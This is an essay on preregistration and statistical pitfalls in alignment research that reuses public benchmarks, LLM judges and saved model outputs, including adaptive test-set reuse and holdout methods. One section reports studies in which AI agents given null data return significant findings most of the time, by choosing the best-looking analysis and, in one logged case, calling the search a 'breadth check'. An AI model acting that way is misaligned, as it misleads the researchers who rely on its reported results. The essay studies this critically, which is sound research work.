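# Preregistration in alignment research that reuses known benchmarks and model outputs

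## What preregistration promises, and why known data is a problem

Preregistration means recording a study's hypotheses and analysis plan where nobody can alter them, before anyone involved knows the results. Medicine adopted it first, for clinical trials, and psychology followed in the 2010s. It remains rare in AI alignment research, which studies whether AI systems do what people intend and how to make sure they do. The usual argument for preregistration assumes that researchers have not seen the data, which is mostly true of clinical trials. Alignment researchers, however, often work with public test sets, published scores and saved model responses that they have already looked at.

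### What a plan contains and where it goes

A plan for an ordinary experiment states the hypothesis and its direction, the outcome to measure, the conditions to compare, the sample size, the rules for excluding bad data and the statistical test. For studies that use large language models (LLMs), Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, add the full prompt text, settings such as temperature (which controls how random the output is), the definition of a valid response and the rule for picking the model. Many alignment studies would also have to name the LLM judge, a language model that scores or labels other models' outputs. A specification is one complete set of these choices (model, prompt, judge, exclusions, metric, test), and it yields one result.

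Most researchers outside medicine register their plans with one of two services, the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted. OSF makes a time-stamped, read-only copy of any file and gives it its own link, as the textbook chapter *Preregistration* describes. Authors can keep the plan private for up to four years, after which it becomes public, according to the Center for Open Science's *Future-proof your research. Preregister your next study*. AsPredicted is a simpler service where users answer nine questions and get a short time-stamped PDF, but it has no searchable directory, according to ZBW's *AsPredicted* page. Users can keep their forms private forever. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Preregistration Revolution* that a researcher could therefore file several plans and show only the convenient one.

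A registered report adds peer review and a promise of publication to preregistration. *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes two rounds of review. Authors first submit their question, methods and analysis plan. If the reviewers approve, the journal gives "in principle acceptance", a promise to publish whatever the results, provided the authors keep to the plan. After the study, the reviewers check that they did, but may not reconsider whether the design was good. A plain preregistration doesn't have to be reviewed, and a journal can still reject the paper because the result is dull.

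Chambers and Tzavella trace the idea of preregistration to the logician Charles Peirce, who wrote in 1878 that the hypothesis should come before the observations that test it. The practice began with a 1997 US law that required clinical trials to be registered and led to the register ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000. By 2005 an international committee of medical editors required registration for publication. Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2017), in *Psychology's Renaissance*, date psychology's turn to 2010–2012, when a handful of events showed experimental psychologists how easily their normal habits produced publishable false findings. The first mainstream journals offered registered reports in 2013. Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn launched AsPredicted in December 2015, when, by their own account, very few researchers preregistered anything. Preregistration is still rare in AI safety evaluation,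 where Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calls it "virtually non-existent".

### The statistics behind the promise

Suppose a model answers 90% of 500 benchmark questions safely. Its score on another 500 questions of the same kind would be slightly different, and the standard error measures the typical size of this variation. Here it is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points. For the difference between two such scores on separate sets of questions, it is about 1.9 points.

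A significance test starts from the null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, a p-value under 0.05 counts as statistically significant. A false positive is a significant result where no real difference exists. When the null hypothesis is true, a test that a researcher fixes in advance and runs once has about a 5% chance of producing one. Power is the probability that the test detects a real effect of a given size. Gringras calculated that 500 cases per group give 80% power to detect a fall of about 5.8 points from a baseline of 90%. With that sample size, a real fall of two points would usually go undetected. Other things being equal, low power also makes a significant result more likely to be a false positive.

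The 5% figure assumes one test. With twenty independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64%. P-hacking means exploiting this by trying specifications until one comes out significant and then reporting that one. HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) means presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first. Both make it hard to tell confirmatory work, which tests a claim fixed beforehand, from exploratory work, which looks for claims worth testing. Exploration is good science, but the data that suggested a claim are a poor test of it, because the claim had little chance of failing.

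### One test, run once, in good faith

In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that honest researchers who run a single test have the same problem as p-hackers. Their argument matters more for alignment research than the one about cheating.

The result of a test *T* depends on the data *y* and on all the choices *φ* that go into the test, such as exclusions, coding rules and which comparison to make. A researcher who fixes the choices in advance computes *T*(*y*; *φ*), while one who is fishing for a result computes *T* under many different *φ* and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers compute a single test but make choices that depend on the data, so they compute *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)). With different data, they would have run a different test that seemed just as sensible.

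In their example, Democrats and Republicans take a short mathematics test framed around either health care or the military, and the hypothesis is that the framing matters. An effect only among men would fit this hypothesis, because men might be more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, because women might be more sensitive to context. The researcher sees one data set, notices one pattern and tests it once, with a good reason for choosing it.

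Choosing which test to run after seeing the data raises the false positive rate. Suppose a researcher expects a fine-tuned model to be less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear) than the model it came from. She has scores for both models on two benchmarks of equal size. She sees a larger gap on the benchmark with realistic conversations, decides that realism makes it the better measure, and tests only that gap. Had the other benchmark shown the larger gap, she would have preferred it for its short, clean questions. If the models do not really differ and the benchmarks are independent, her test will be significant at the 5% level whenever either benchmark would have given a significant result. The probability of that is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, and with five benchmarks it rises to about 23%. Her reported p-value is not adjusted for this choice, and she remembers running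 only one test.

A p-value depends on what would have happened in data sets the researcher didn't observe, so it also depends on how the researcher would have analyzed them. In the toy case one can count the possible analyses and correct for them, but in a real study nobody can list all the analyses that would have seemed natural under other data. The correction therefore can't be calculated, and nobody can tell whether the p-value is roughly right or badly wrong.

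Researchers sometimes reply that they would have run the same analysis whatever the data. Gelman and Loken find this hard to believe, and ask why those researchers did not preregister it. They also point to two studies of the menstrual cycle, published in the same journal in the same year, that compared different sets of days, though each could claim to follow the literature. Another reply is that a paper should report what the researchers found, and that they would have written a different paper if they had found something else. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this reply, but anyone who accepts it has to give up the p-value and treat the result as exploratory.

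Forking paths do little harm when real effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. Benchmarks often have thousands of questions, which helps, but many alignment claims compare models, so the sample size is the number of models. For example, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared how well models recognise harmless behaviour in transcripts of AI agents with how safely the same models behave as agents. With seven models, the rank correlation was −0.64, which the researchers interpreted as a trade-off. With 18 models, it was +0.02. If two rankings of seven models are unrelated, the standard error of their correlation is about 0.4, so a correlation of −0.64 is not very surprising.

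### What alignment researchers reuse

Public benchmarks are the most common case. Gringras ran six leading models on existing tests of social bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy, to see whether safety scores change when a model works inside a larger agent system. The study's 60,112 scored responses were new, but many readers of the field's papers could have guessed roughly how models would score on the existing questions.

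Other studies never run a language model. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) fits statistical models to the scores on Hugging Face's public leaderboard. It reports a "somewhat puzzling" positive correlation between a test of expert knowledge and a test of reasoning over long texts, and suggests that expert knowledge requires holding a lot of context. A test of following instructions correlated negatively with both, which the paper attributes to the distinct nature of the task. Both explanations are reasonable, but it is hard to think of a correlation that could not have been given a reasonable explanation, so such readings are exploratory.

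Model zoos are public collections of trained models, often with published scores. *AuditBench* (2026) supplies a suite of models trained to have hidden behaviours, so that researchers can compare tools for uncovering them. Anyone who later tries a new tool on the suite can see how earlier tools performed before deciding what counts as success. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), which compares 13 models, the safety rank of one public model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine positions depending on the benchmark and scoring. A researcher who knows those results could make the model look safe or unsafe by choosing the benchmark, and could give a defensible reason for either choice.

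In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) closely read hundreds of public transcripts, which record everything an AI agent did during a test, to build a catalogue of ways in which scores can be misleading. Reading the transcripts first was right for that purpose. But a later study testing how common one of those failures is could not use the same transcripts as fresh evidence.

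Saved outputs are model responses, transcripts or scores from earlier runs that researchers analyse again. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) took 3,810 passing attempts from saved evaluation runs and had a judge decide whether each agent had earned its pass. The researchers knew that every attempt had originally been labelled a pass, but the judge's labels did not exist yet. Such mixtures of known and new data are typical, so prior exposure is a matter of degree. Prior exposure is everything the researchers already know about the data when they write the plan, together with the information available to any AI tools they use. The tools count because a language model that helps to draft an analysis may have been trained on the benchmark's published results.

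### The guarantee, and what survives without it

Preregistration protects a p-value because the analysis plan did not depend on the results. In Gelman and Loken's notation, it shows that the researcher computed *T*(*y*; *φ*), where the analysis choices *φ* do not depend on the data *y*, rather than *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)), where they do. The time stamp is good evidence of this when the data did not yet exist. When the researcher had already seen the data, the time stamp proves only that the plan is older than the final run of the script, and the plan itself may be *φ*(*y*). Even an honest researcher cannot rule this out, because she does not know what plan she would have written if the scores had been different. Nosek and colleagues add that hindsight makes people sincerely believe they would have predicted what they saw.

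Nosek and colleagues note that an analyst could test a prediction on a data set that hundreds of others have examined, so long as she knows nothing of what they found. Thomas and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they say that the protection depends on the data not existing at the time of commitment. Released language models, however, come close to the worst case, because anyone can run one, look at the output, revise and run it again for very little money. Collecting "new" responses after registering does not help much, because the same model given the same questions will tend to answer as it did before.

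Researchers can also learn about data they haven't seen from related data they have. Nosek and colleagues imagine a political scientist who plans to relate religiosity to volunteering in a survey where she has only looked at ideology and charitable giving. She can guess from those how the new variables will behave. Scores on one benchmark can similarly help a researcher predict scores on another, though how much seems to depend on the benchmarks. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22.

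So a researcher who already knows the results cannot offer preregistration's usual guarantee. She can still write a plan for three other purposes, but only the last lets her interpret a p-value in the usual way.

Preregistration can limit later choices even when the researcher knows the headline scores, because they have usually not yet settled on every exclusion rule, judge and test. Gringras found that scoring refusals by keyword instead of with an LLM judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. A plan that names the judge fixes that choice in advance, but it does not limit choices the researcher has already made, such as the benchmark and hypothesis.

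Preregistration can disclose what the researchers already knew. In *Preregistration of secondary data analysis*, van den Akker, Campbell and colleagues (2021) ask researchers to set out the theory and earlier literature behind each hypothesis, so that readers can judge whether it follows from them or has been tainted by prior knowledge of the data. They also ask when each author first downloaded and opened the data, since someone may have edited the data set in the meantime. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a language-model study with a plan registered on OSF in November 2026, sets out in an appendix what its authors knew before they froze the plan. Disclosure doesn't make the p-value less doubtful, but it lets readers see why it is doubtful and discount it accordingly.

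Preregistration can also prepare a test on unseen evidence. The researcher openly treats the known data as exploratory and commits to one analysis of evidence she has not seen: held-out data she set aside at the start, new questions, or, in the protocol of Thomas and colleagues, the next suitable model that any of several companies releases. The plan then comes before the evidence, but only if none of that evidence has been seen already, and this strict condition is easy to break in practice. Gringras registered a follow-up experiment on a fresh sample that was not supposed to overlap with the main data. The sample's 300 bias questions and 300 truthfulness questions turned out to be in the main data too, and the paper reports the follow-up as purely descriptive.

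## How a plan written after seeing the data goes wrong

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a safety reminder in the system prompt makes a model give fewer unsafe answers. She randomly splits a benchmark of 800 dangerous requests, sending 400 with the reminder and 400 without. The reminder actually has no effect, and the model answers unsafely 20% of the time in both conditions. The measured difference has a standard error of √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 400), or 2.83 percentage points, so the difference has to reach about 5.5 points to be significant at the 5% level.

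A researcher reads through the model's answers and compares some scores before she writes a plan, registers it and runs the registered analysis. What she has seen partly determines which choices seem sensible to her, even though she isn't trying to cheat.

### Where the exposure gets in

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 choices that researchers make in such experiments, from the model family to the number of retries after a failed response. Many have no obvious default. The paper also offers a template for fixing these choices in advance, but a researcher who has already seen the answers can fill it in with the choices that worked.

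The research question is the easiest choice to overlook. Suppose the benchmark covers eight topics with 100 requests each, about 50 per condition. The standard error of the difference between conditions is 8 points within each topic, and the topics share no requests, so their results are independent. By chance alone, the largest apparent improvement would average about 11 points. If it appears in the self-harm requests, she will probably think of a reason why reminders matter most there, and her plan will be about self-harm. This can happen even if she didn't run the comparison herself. Baldwin, Pingault and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis*, point out that earlier work on related questions, or just reading other people's papers on a data set, can bias researchers towards certain analyses.

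If she has saved answers from several models, she can choose the one on which the reminder looked best and describe it as the newest or the most widely used. Choosing the reminder's wording after seeing the answers is less clearly wrong. Researchers normally improve a prompt by reading the responses, and one wording may really work better than another, so there is nothing wrong with trying ten. The problem is estimating the best wording's effect from the same requests she used to choose it.

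The choice of judge differs from the other choices because a judge can be consistently wrong. Suppose the reminder makes the model add warnings to its answers without changing what it gives away, and one judge treats a warning as a sign of safety. With this judge, the reminder will appear to work on the original requests and on 800 or even 80,000 new ones. Testing on new requests would reveal that a topic was chosen for its lucky gap, but not that a judge was chosen because its mistakes happened to favour the hypothesis.

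Exclusions can change the result even when few answers are in doubt. Suppose the judge finds 80 unsafe answers in each condition, and another 14 answers with the reminder and 26 without it are garbled or cut off. If the researcher counts these answers as safe, the difference is zero. If she drops them, the reminder lowers the unsafe rate by 0.7 points, and if she counts them as unsafe, by 3 points. She could defend any of these rules. She could also defend different metrics, such as the share of unsafe answers, the average harm on a five-point scale, or the share of requests that get at least one unsafe answer in several attempts.

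Readers have the most trouble detecting questions that were left out of the plan. She may also have checked whether the reminder reduced sycophancy or caused needless refusals, then dropped those questions when she saw little effect. Her plan then contains one hypothesis, so readers see one test and no reason to correct for multiple comparisons. Baldwin and colleagues describe the worst case as a researcher who runs several preliminary analyses, pursues the ones with notable results, and posts a preregistration that is "effectively post hoc". They also cite a check of 323 clinical trials published in leading medical journals in 2008, which found that investigators had registered 45 of them only after the study was complete.

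### What selection does to the numbers

Three models, two wordings of the reminder, two judges and two rules for garbled answers already make 24 specifications. If these were independent, each with its own 800 requests, the chance that at least one gave p < 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%, counting differences in either direction. The chance of at least one significant fall in unsafe answers, which is what she hopes for, would be about 46%.

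The largest fall in unsafe answers among the 24 specifications averages 1.95 standard errors, or about 5.5 points. So even when the reminder is useless, the best-looking specification is typically borderline significant and makes the reminder appear to prevent more than a quarter of all unsafe answers.

Real specifications overlap, which lowers these figures. Two judges reading the same answers will agree about most of them, and dropping 40 garbled answers leaves the other 760 unchanged. When one specification looks good by luck, similar ones tend to look good too, so 24 specifications give far fewer than 24 separate chances of a lucky result. The table gives the figures for normally distributed estimates when every pair of specifications has the same correlation.

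| Correlation between specifications | Chance of at least one p < 0.05 | Average of the largest fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 71% | 5.5 points |
| 0.5 | 46% | 3.9 points |
| 0.8 | 24% | 2.5 points |
| 1 | 5% | 0 points |

A second metric computed from the same labels probably adds little compared with a second model or a new topic. In a real study, nobody knows the correlations well, and they cover only the specifications somebody thought to write down.

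Registering the winning specification afterwards doesn't change these figures. The registered script reads the same saved outputs and returns the same difference and p-value, so the "confirmatory" test can't fail. Correcting for the number of registered tests doesn't help either, because she registered only one. If she ran the winning specification on 800 new requests, the expected difference would again be zero and the false positive rate would be 5%, as long as the judge is unbiased.

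### How much a glimpse can cost

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, derive a limit on this kind of error that does not depend on how the researcher searched. In their model she could report any of *m* estimates φ₁, …, φₘ, whose true values are μ₁, …, μₘ. She looks at the data and reports estimate number *T*. The selection bias is the average gap between what she reports and the truth, and it satisfies

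|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ √(2 I(T; φ)).

Here σ is the standard error of each estimate, if the estimates are roughly normal. The term *I*(*T*; φ) is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates, which measures how strongly the choice depends on how the estimates happened to come out. If she chose before looking, the mutual information and the bias are both zero. If she always takes the largest of *m* equally promising estimates, the mutual information is the natural logarithm of *m*.

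For 24 options and a standard error of 2.83 points, the bound is 2.83 × √(2 ln 24), or 7.1 points. The true average for independent specifications was 5.5 points, so the bound is loose but still useful. It also holds for overlapping specifications, and it grows slowly with the number of options, reaching 11.2 points for 2,430 options.

Seeing the data before writing the plan can bias the result only if it reveals something about the noise in the estimates. If the researcher has seen the unsafe rate across all 800 answers together, she knows something useful about the benchmark but almost nothing about the difference between the two conditions. Russo and Zou give a similar example in which a biologist selects the biomarkers that vary most and reports their averages. The sample mean and sample variance of normally distributed data are independent, so this selection causes no bias.

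Many people who plan a reanalysis have seen only a leaderboard or an abstract. Their choice of specification cannot contain more information about the estimates than that summary did, so a vague summary limits the bias. A full ranking of the 24 specifications leaves the bound on the bias at 7.1 points, because an analyst only needs to know which one came top. If she has heard only which six did best, in no particular order, and picks one at random, the bound falls to 2.83 × √(2 ln 4), or 4.7 points.

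An abstract that describes the winning specification in full is as bad as the ranking. If it names only the winner's model and judge, there are six possible combinations, and the bound is 2.83 × √(2 ln 6), or 5.4 points. Suppose instead that she learns only that the reminder reduced unsafe answers under one specification, and that she would have used a different, independent one if it had not. There were two possible messages, so the mutual information is at most ln 2 and the bound is 3.3 points. The actual bias is 1.1 points, because half the time she adopts an estimate that is on average 2.3 points too favourable, and otherwise she uses an unbiased one. But the bound applies to the average bias over all the results the abstract might have reported. Once she has read that the reminder reduced unsafe answers, she should expect the estimate to be 2.3 points too favourable.

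The bias also shrinks when a real effect stands out. In Russo and Zou's simulation of 1,000 estimates, only one of which reflected a real effect, picking the largest estimate caused less bias as that effect grew. When the effect is strong, the researcher would pick the same estimate in nearly any data set, so her choice depends little on the noise in this one.

The mutual information bound is better for comparing kinds of exposure to the data than for correcting a published result. To calculate the mutual information exactly, a researcher would have to know what they would have chosen had the scores been different, which Gelman and Loken thought researchers could not know. The bound also concerns the size of the estimate and does not directly give a corrected p-value.

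### How far human analysts differ

The best-known measurement of how flexible analysis affects false positives comes from psychology. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments with no real effect and let the analyst choose between two outcome measures, add ten participants per group after a first look at the results, adjust for gender, or leave out one of three conditions. Each of these common freedoms alone raised the false positive rate from 5% to between 8% and 13%. All four together raised it to 61%, about the rate expected from 18 independent tests. They also ran a real experiment and used similar freedoms to report that listening to a Beatles song had made students about a year and a half younger.

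In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) tested whether sensible people would actually choose different analyses, which a simulation can't show. They gave 29 teams the same records of football players and referees and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect in that direction and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the spread.

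In a later project, many teams used the same data set to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes, and the teams' beliefs do seem to have affected their results. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) reports that the estimates ranged from large and negative to large and positive, and that a reanalysis found they correlated strongly with the teams' own views on immigration policy.

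Both projects measured how much room analysts have for p-hacking. They did not measure p-hacking itself, since each team had to settle on its own answer without seeing everyone else's. A researcher who had seen all 29 red-card results before writing her plan could have registered an analysis that gave "no significant effect" or one that gave "nearly three times the odds", and cited a competent team that had analysed the data the same way.

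### When a language model does the scoring

Alignment researchers have freedoms that those football analysts lacked, because they often produce the labels as well as analysing them. Social scientists who use LLMs to classify texts are in the same position. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models label the texts from 37 classification tasks that already had human labels, using five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each one with the human labels and again with every set of model labels.

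For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, some combination of model and prompt produced one. Where the human labels did show a difference, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and some combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68.3%. Restricting the search to the seven best models lowered the false-positive figure to 69.7%, so a researcher who wanted a significant result would still have a good chance of finding one with a method that looked respectable.

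Those figures describe a researcher who searches through combinations. Baumann and colleagues also calculated how often a researcher who picks one reasonable combination and sticks to it reaches a wrong conclusion. This happens about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% of the time with the smallest. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. When there was no real difference, GPT-4o produced a false positive 26% of the time, about five times the nominal rate. So a plan that names the judge in advance prevents the search, but the judge's errors can still lead to a wrong conclusion.

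Some of this error is less serious than it sounds. The human labels come from a limited sample of texts, so p = 0.04 with one set of labels and p = 0.06 with another is not much of a disagreement, and error rates were highest near the significance threshold. The models are also old. Larger models did better in the study, and current judges presumably make fewer mistakes. But in one task, even labels that scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure led to wrong conclusions half the time, probably because the errors fell unevenly across the groups being compared.

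Baumann and colleagues found that the general style of the prompt, such as whether it was detailed or included examples, explained almost none of the variation in risk. Yet rewording a prompt could change the conclusion. These findings are consistent if rewordings shift results in unpredictable directions. In that case, a researcher can't tell which wording will favour her hypothesis until she tries it, but trying one takes little effort.

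Vaccaro's own demonstration concerns anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the true value, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 specifications. On her index, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from strongly negative values, where the estimates moved away from the anchor, to values above 1. A researcher could have truthfully reported that three models from different families all showed human-like anchoring, and this would have looked like a robustness check even if the researcher had picked the models and questions to get that result.

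Some of the spread across the 2,430 results is probably real rather than noise, because models may differ in how strongly they anchor, and a distant anchor may work differently from a near one. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and takes no position on whether LLMs anchor. Even if the variation is real, a researcher who has seen strong anchoring in one model and none in another can register a claim about "LLMs" and name the model that supports it.

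Vaccaro thinks the low cost of these experiments makes the problem worse, because studies with human participants are expensive enough to discourage such searching. Publishing the code does not solve it, because anyone who reruns the code sees only the version the researcher kept, not those she abandoned. Thomas and colleagues likewise warn that a manipulated result may look reproducible when others run the same configuration on the same model.

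### When an AI agent does the looking

Researchers increasingly give an AI agent the data and let it find an analysis. To test how this affects p-values, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and no effect on any outcome, then asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". The agents could choose the outcome, the follow-up period, the subgroup and the details of the regression. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97 of 99 data sets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. The instructions did not ask for significance, and they encouraged the agents to discuss how exploratory the finding was.

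The analyses themselves were mostly sound. In a companion simulation, the researchers ran Luna's programs on thousands of new data sets that contained no real effect. The programs gave significant results between 4.1% and 5.9% of the time, close to the expected 5%. The false positives came from choosing the analysis and testing it on the same data, as with the safety reminder.

Unlike a person, an agent can start again with no memory of the data it saw. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure the selection. They draw small subsamples of the data and sort them by whether the chosen analysis gives a p-value at least as good as the original one. Then they run a fresh agent on each subsample and count how often it picks the same analysis. In the simulated trials, Luna picked it in about 10% of the favourable subsamples and 0.3% of the others. Correcting the p-values for this difference reduced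 the false positive rate to 5.1%.

The correction assumes that the agent's instructions don't depend on the data. If a researcher reads the answers and then tells the agent to concentrate on self-harm, the researcher has already made a selection. Replaying the agent won't reveal that selection, and the researcher's own decision can't be replayed.

An agent's own account of what it did doesn't help much either. In another test, Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna real survey data on immigration and welfare and asked it to lead with the most compelling finding. Luna ran the same regression on six outcomes, called this a "breadth check" in its log, and then chose the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate". When they replayed the test, Luna picked that analysis in 79 of 500 subsamples where the result looked favourable and in 32 of 500 where it didn't. Correcting for this selection raised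 the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, so selection had exaggerated the evidence, but the finding survived.

Agents seem to recognise blatant p-hacking. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 analysis sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex on four published papers that found no effect. Both agents refused an explicit request to produce significant results and called it misconduct. Thomas and colleagues cite this study among their evidence that AI research systems p-hack often and without human direction. The refusals don't support that claim, but they don't refute it either, since an agent can refuse to manufacture a result and still pick the best-looking one when asked for something compelling.

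Thomas and colleagues' other source, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), tested two automated research systems for several such faults. One experiment let one of the systems, Agent Laboratory, choose among 20 benchmarks. In 1,000 runs it made 945 explicit choices, which depended heavily on each benchmark's position in the list. This is a bad way to choose a benchmark, but it isn't p-hacking, because the order of a list carries no information about the results. In Russo and Zou's terms, the mutual information is zero, so the choice causes no selection bias.

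Telling an agent what to believe now seems to matter less than asking it for a striking result. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that gave agents pro- or anti-immigration personas. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found significant negative effects on support for welfare, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found significant positive ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports something similar for Claude Code and Codex on the same question, where giving the agents a prior opinion changed their methods and how they described the results, but not their overall estimates or verdicts. However, Luna was also the agent that found a significant result in nearly every data set with no real effect.

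If a researcher gives an agent her saved outputs and asks it to draft a preregistration, the agent writes the plan after seeing the data, even if she has never opened the file. She can at least keep the agent's log, which may show what it tried before it settled on the plan.

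## Whether repeated use of public benchmarks has misled researchers

A researcher can follow an honest plan exactly and still rely on a benchmark that thousands of others have already used. New models and methods tend to build on whatever scored well before. Choosing the next model or analysis based on earlier results on the same test data is called adaptive reuse, and in theory it can quickly make a benchmark unreliable. Studies of image classifiers in 2019 found that it had done very little damage, but newer work gives reason to doubt that safety benchmarks are equally robust.

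### Why hiding the answers is not enough

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, and a model's true score is what it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. A standard bound puts one model's measured score within 1.4 percentage points of its true score with 95% confidence. If someone picks 1,000 models before seeing any results, the same bound puts all 1,000 scores within 2.3 points, and for a million models the figure is 3.0 points. The error bound grows roughly with √(log *k* / *n*), where *k* is the number of models and *n* the number of questions, so a test set of this size can accurately score a very large number of models picked in advance.

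The usual statistical guarantee for reusing a test set holds only if nobody uses earlier scores to choose later models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) points out that when people do, the bias can reach the order of √(*k*/*n*) for *k* models tested on *n* examples.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack that shows how this happens. Suppose an organiser has 4,000 transcripts, each labelled honest or deceptive, and keeps the labels secret. An attacker submits 1,000 lists of random guesses and gets back a score for each. About half the lists score 50% or better by luck. The attacker keeps those and takes their majority vote on each transcript. The combined list will score about 61%, compared with about 52.6% for the luckiest single list, but it would be right only half the time on new transcripts.

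The attack works because each list he kept agrees with the secret labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small agreements. He needed only the scores to do this and never saw a label. A researcher who tries many tweaks to a deception detector and combines all those that raised its score is doing something similar, although the tweaks aren't random guesses.

Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, deals with repeated use of the same test data by splitting the hidden test set in two. Teams see their scores on one part during the competition, and Kaggle uses the other part for the final ranking. The final ranking is sound because teams get no feedback from the second part until the end, but public leaderboard scores can still be inflated.

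### Two ways to reuse a test set safely

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a method that lets a researcher consult the same held-out data many times. She can do whatever she likes with the training data, but an algorithm stands between her and the holdout. Each time she asks about a detector's accuracy, the algorithm does the following:

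1. It calculates the accuracy on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, say four points with a little random noise added, it reports the training accuracy.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the holdout accuracy plus some random noise, and takes one off a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

She could have calculated the training accuracy herself, so in step 2 she learns only that it roughly agrees with the holdout accuracy. The noise keeps any single holdout example from having much influence on the answers, which makes it hard to tune a detector to those examples. She uses up the budget only when she has overfitted, so she can ask a great many questions as long as most of her ideas do about as well on the holdout data as on the training data.

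Dwork and colleagues tested this with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could really do better than 50%. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, and an analyst who saw the two figures agree would probably have believed them. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true one. In a second experiment, 20 attributes carried a real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier when using the reusable holdout.

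The formal guarantee needs far more data than most benchmarks have. The paper's formula requires about 1.4 million holdout examples to answer 100 questions to within ten points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof are not intended for direct use, and their experiment used looser settings.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is simpler and was designed for leaderboards. It stores the best error rate so far and reports a new one only when a submission beats it by a fixed step. Suppose the record is 20% and the step is one point. A team whose model has an error rate of 19.4% sees only the old record of 20%. A team at 18.7% has beaten the record by more than a point, so it sees its own result, rounded to 19%. The record can fall by a full point at most 100 times, however many models people submit, so the leaderboard can reveal only a limited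 amount of information.

The Ladder's worst-case error grows with the cube root of log *k* / *n* rather than √(*k*/*n*). A version without a fixed step updates the best score only when a submission improves on it by about one standard error. When Blum and Hardt used this version to rerun a Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, the ranking hardly changed. But the Ladder reports only the best score so far, so it can't be used to find out how often the fifth-best model deceives its users.

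Both remedies require someone to control access to the data from the start, so neither can be applied once the questions, the answers and other models' outputs are public.

### The reassuring results of 2019

Hardly anyone used these safeguards, so we would expect scores on the most popular image benchmarks to have become unreliable by the late 2010s. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for two of them, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, drawing from the original sources and following the original labelling procedures as closely as they could.

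Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues split each drop into three parts: an adaptivity gap, from fitting models to the old test images; a distribution gap, from the new images being different in kind; and sampling error. The sampling error was far too small to explain the drops. For a single model, there is no clear way to separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap.

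Later models lost less accuracy on the new test sets than earlier models did. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test sets, later models should have lost more, because there had been more time to overfit. Each point of improvement on the old CIFAR-10 test set came with about 1.7 points on the new one, and each point on ImageNet with about 1.1. The ranking of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues could also recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate images, so the new images were probably just a little harder.

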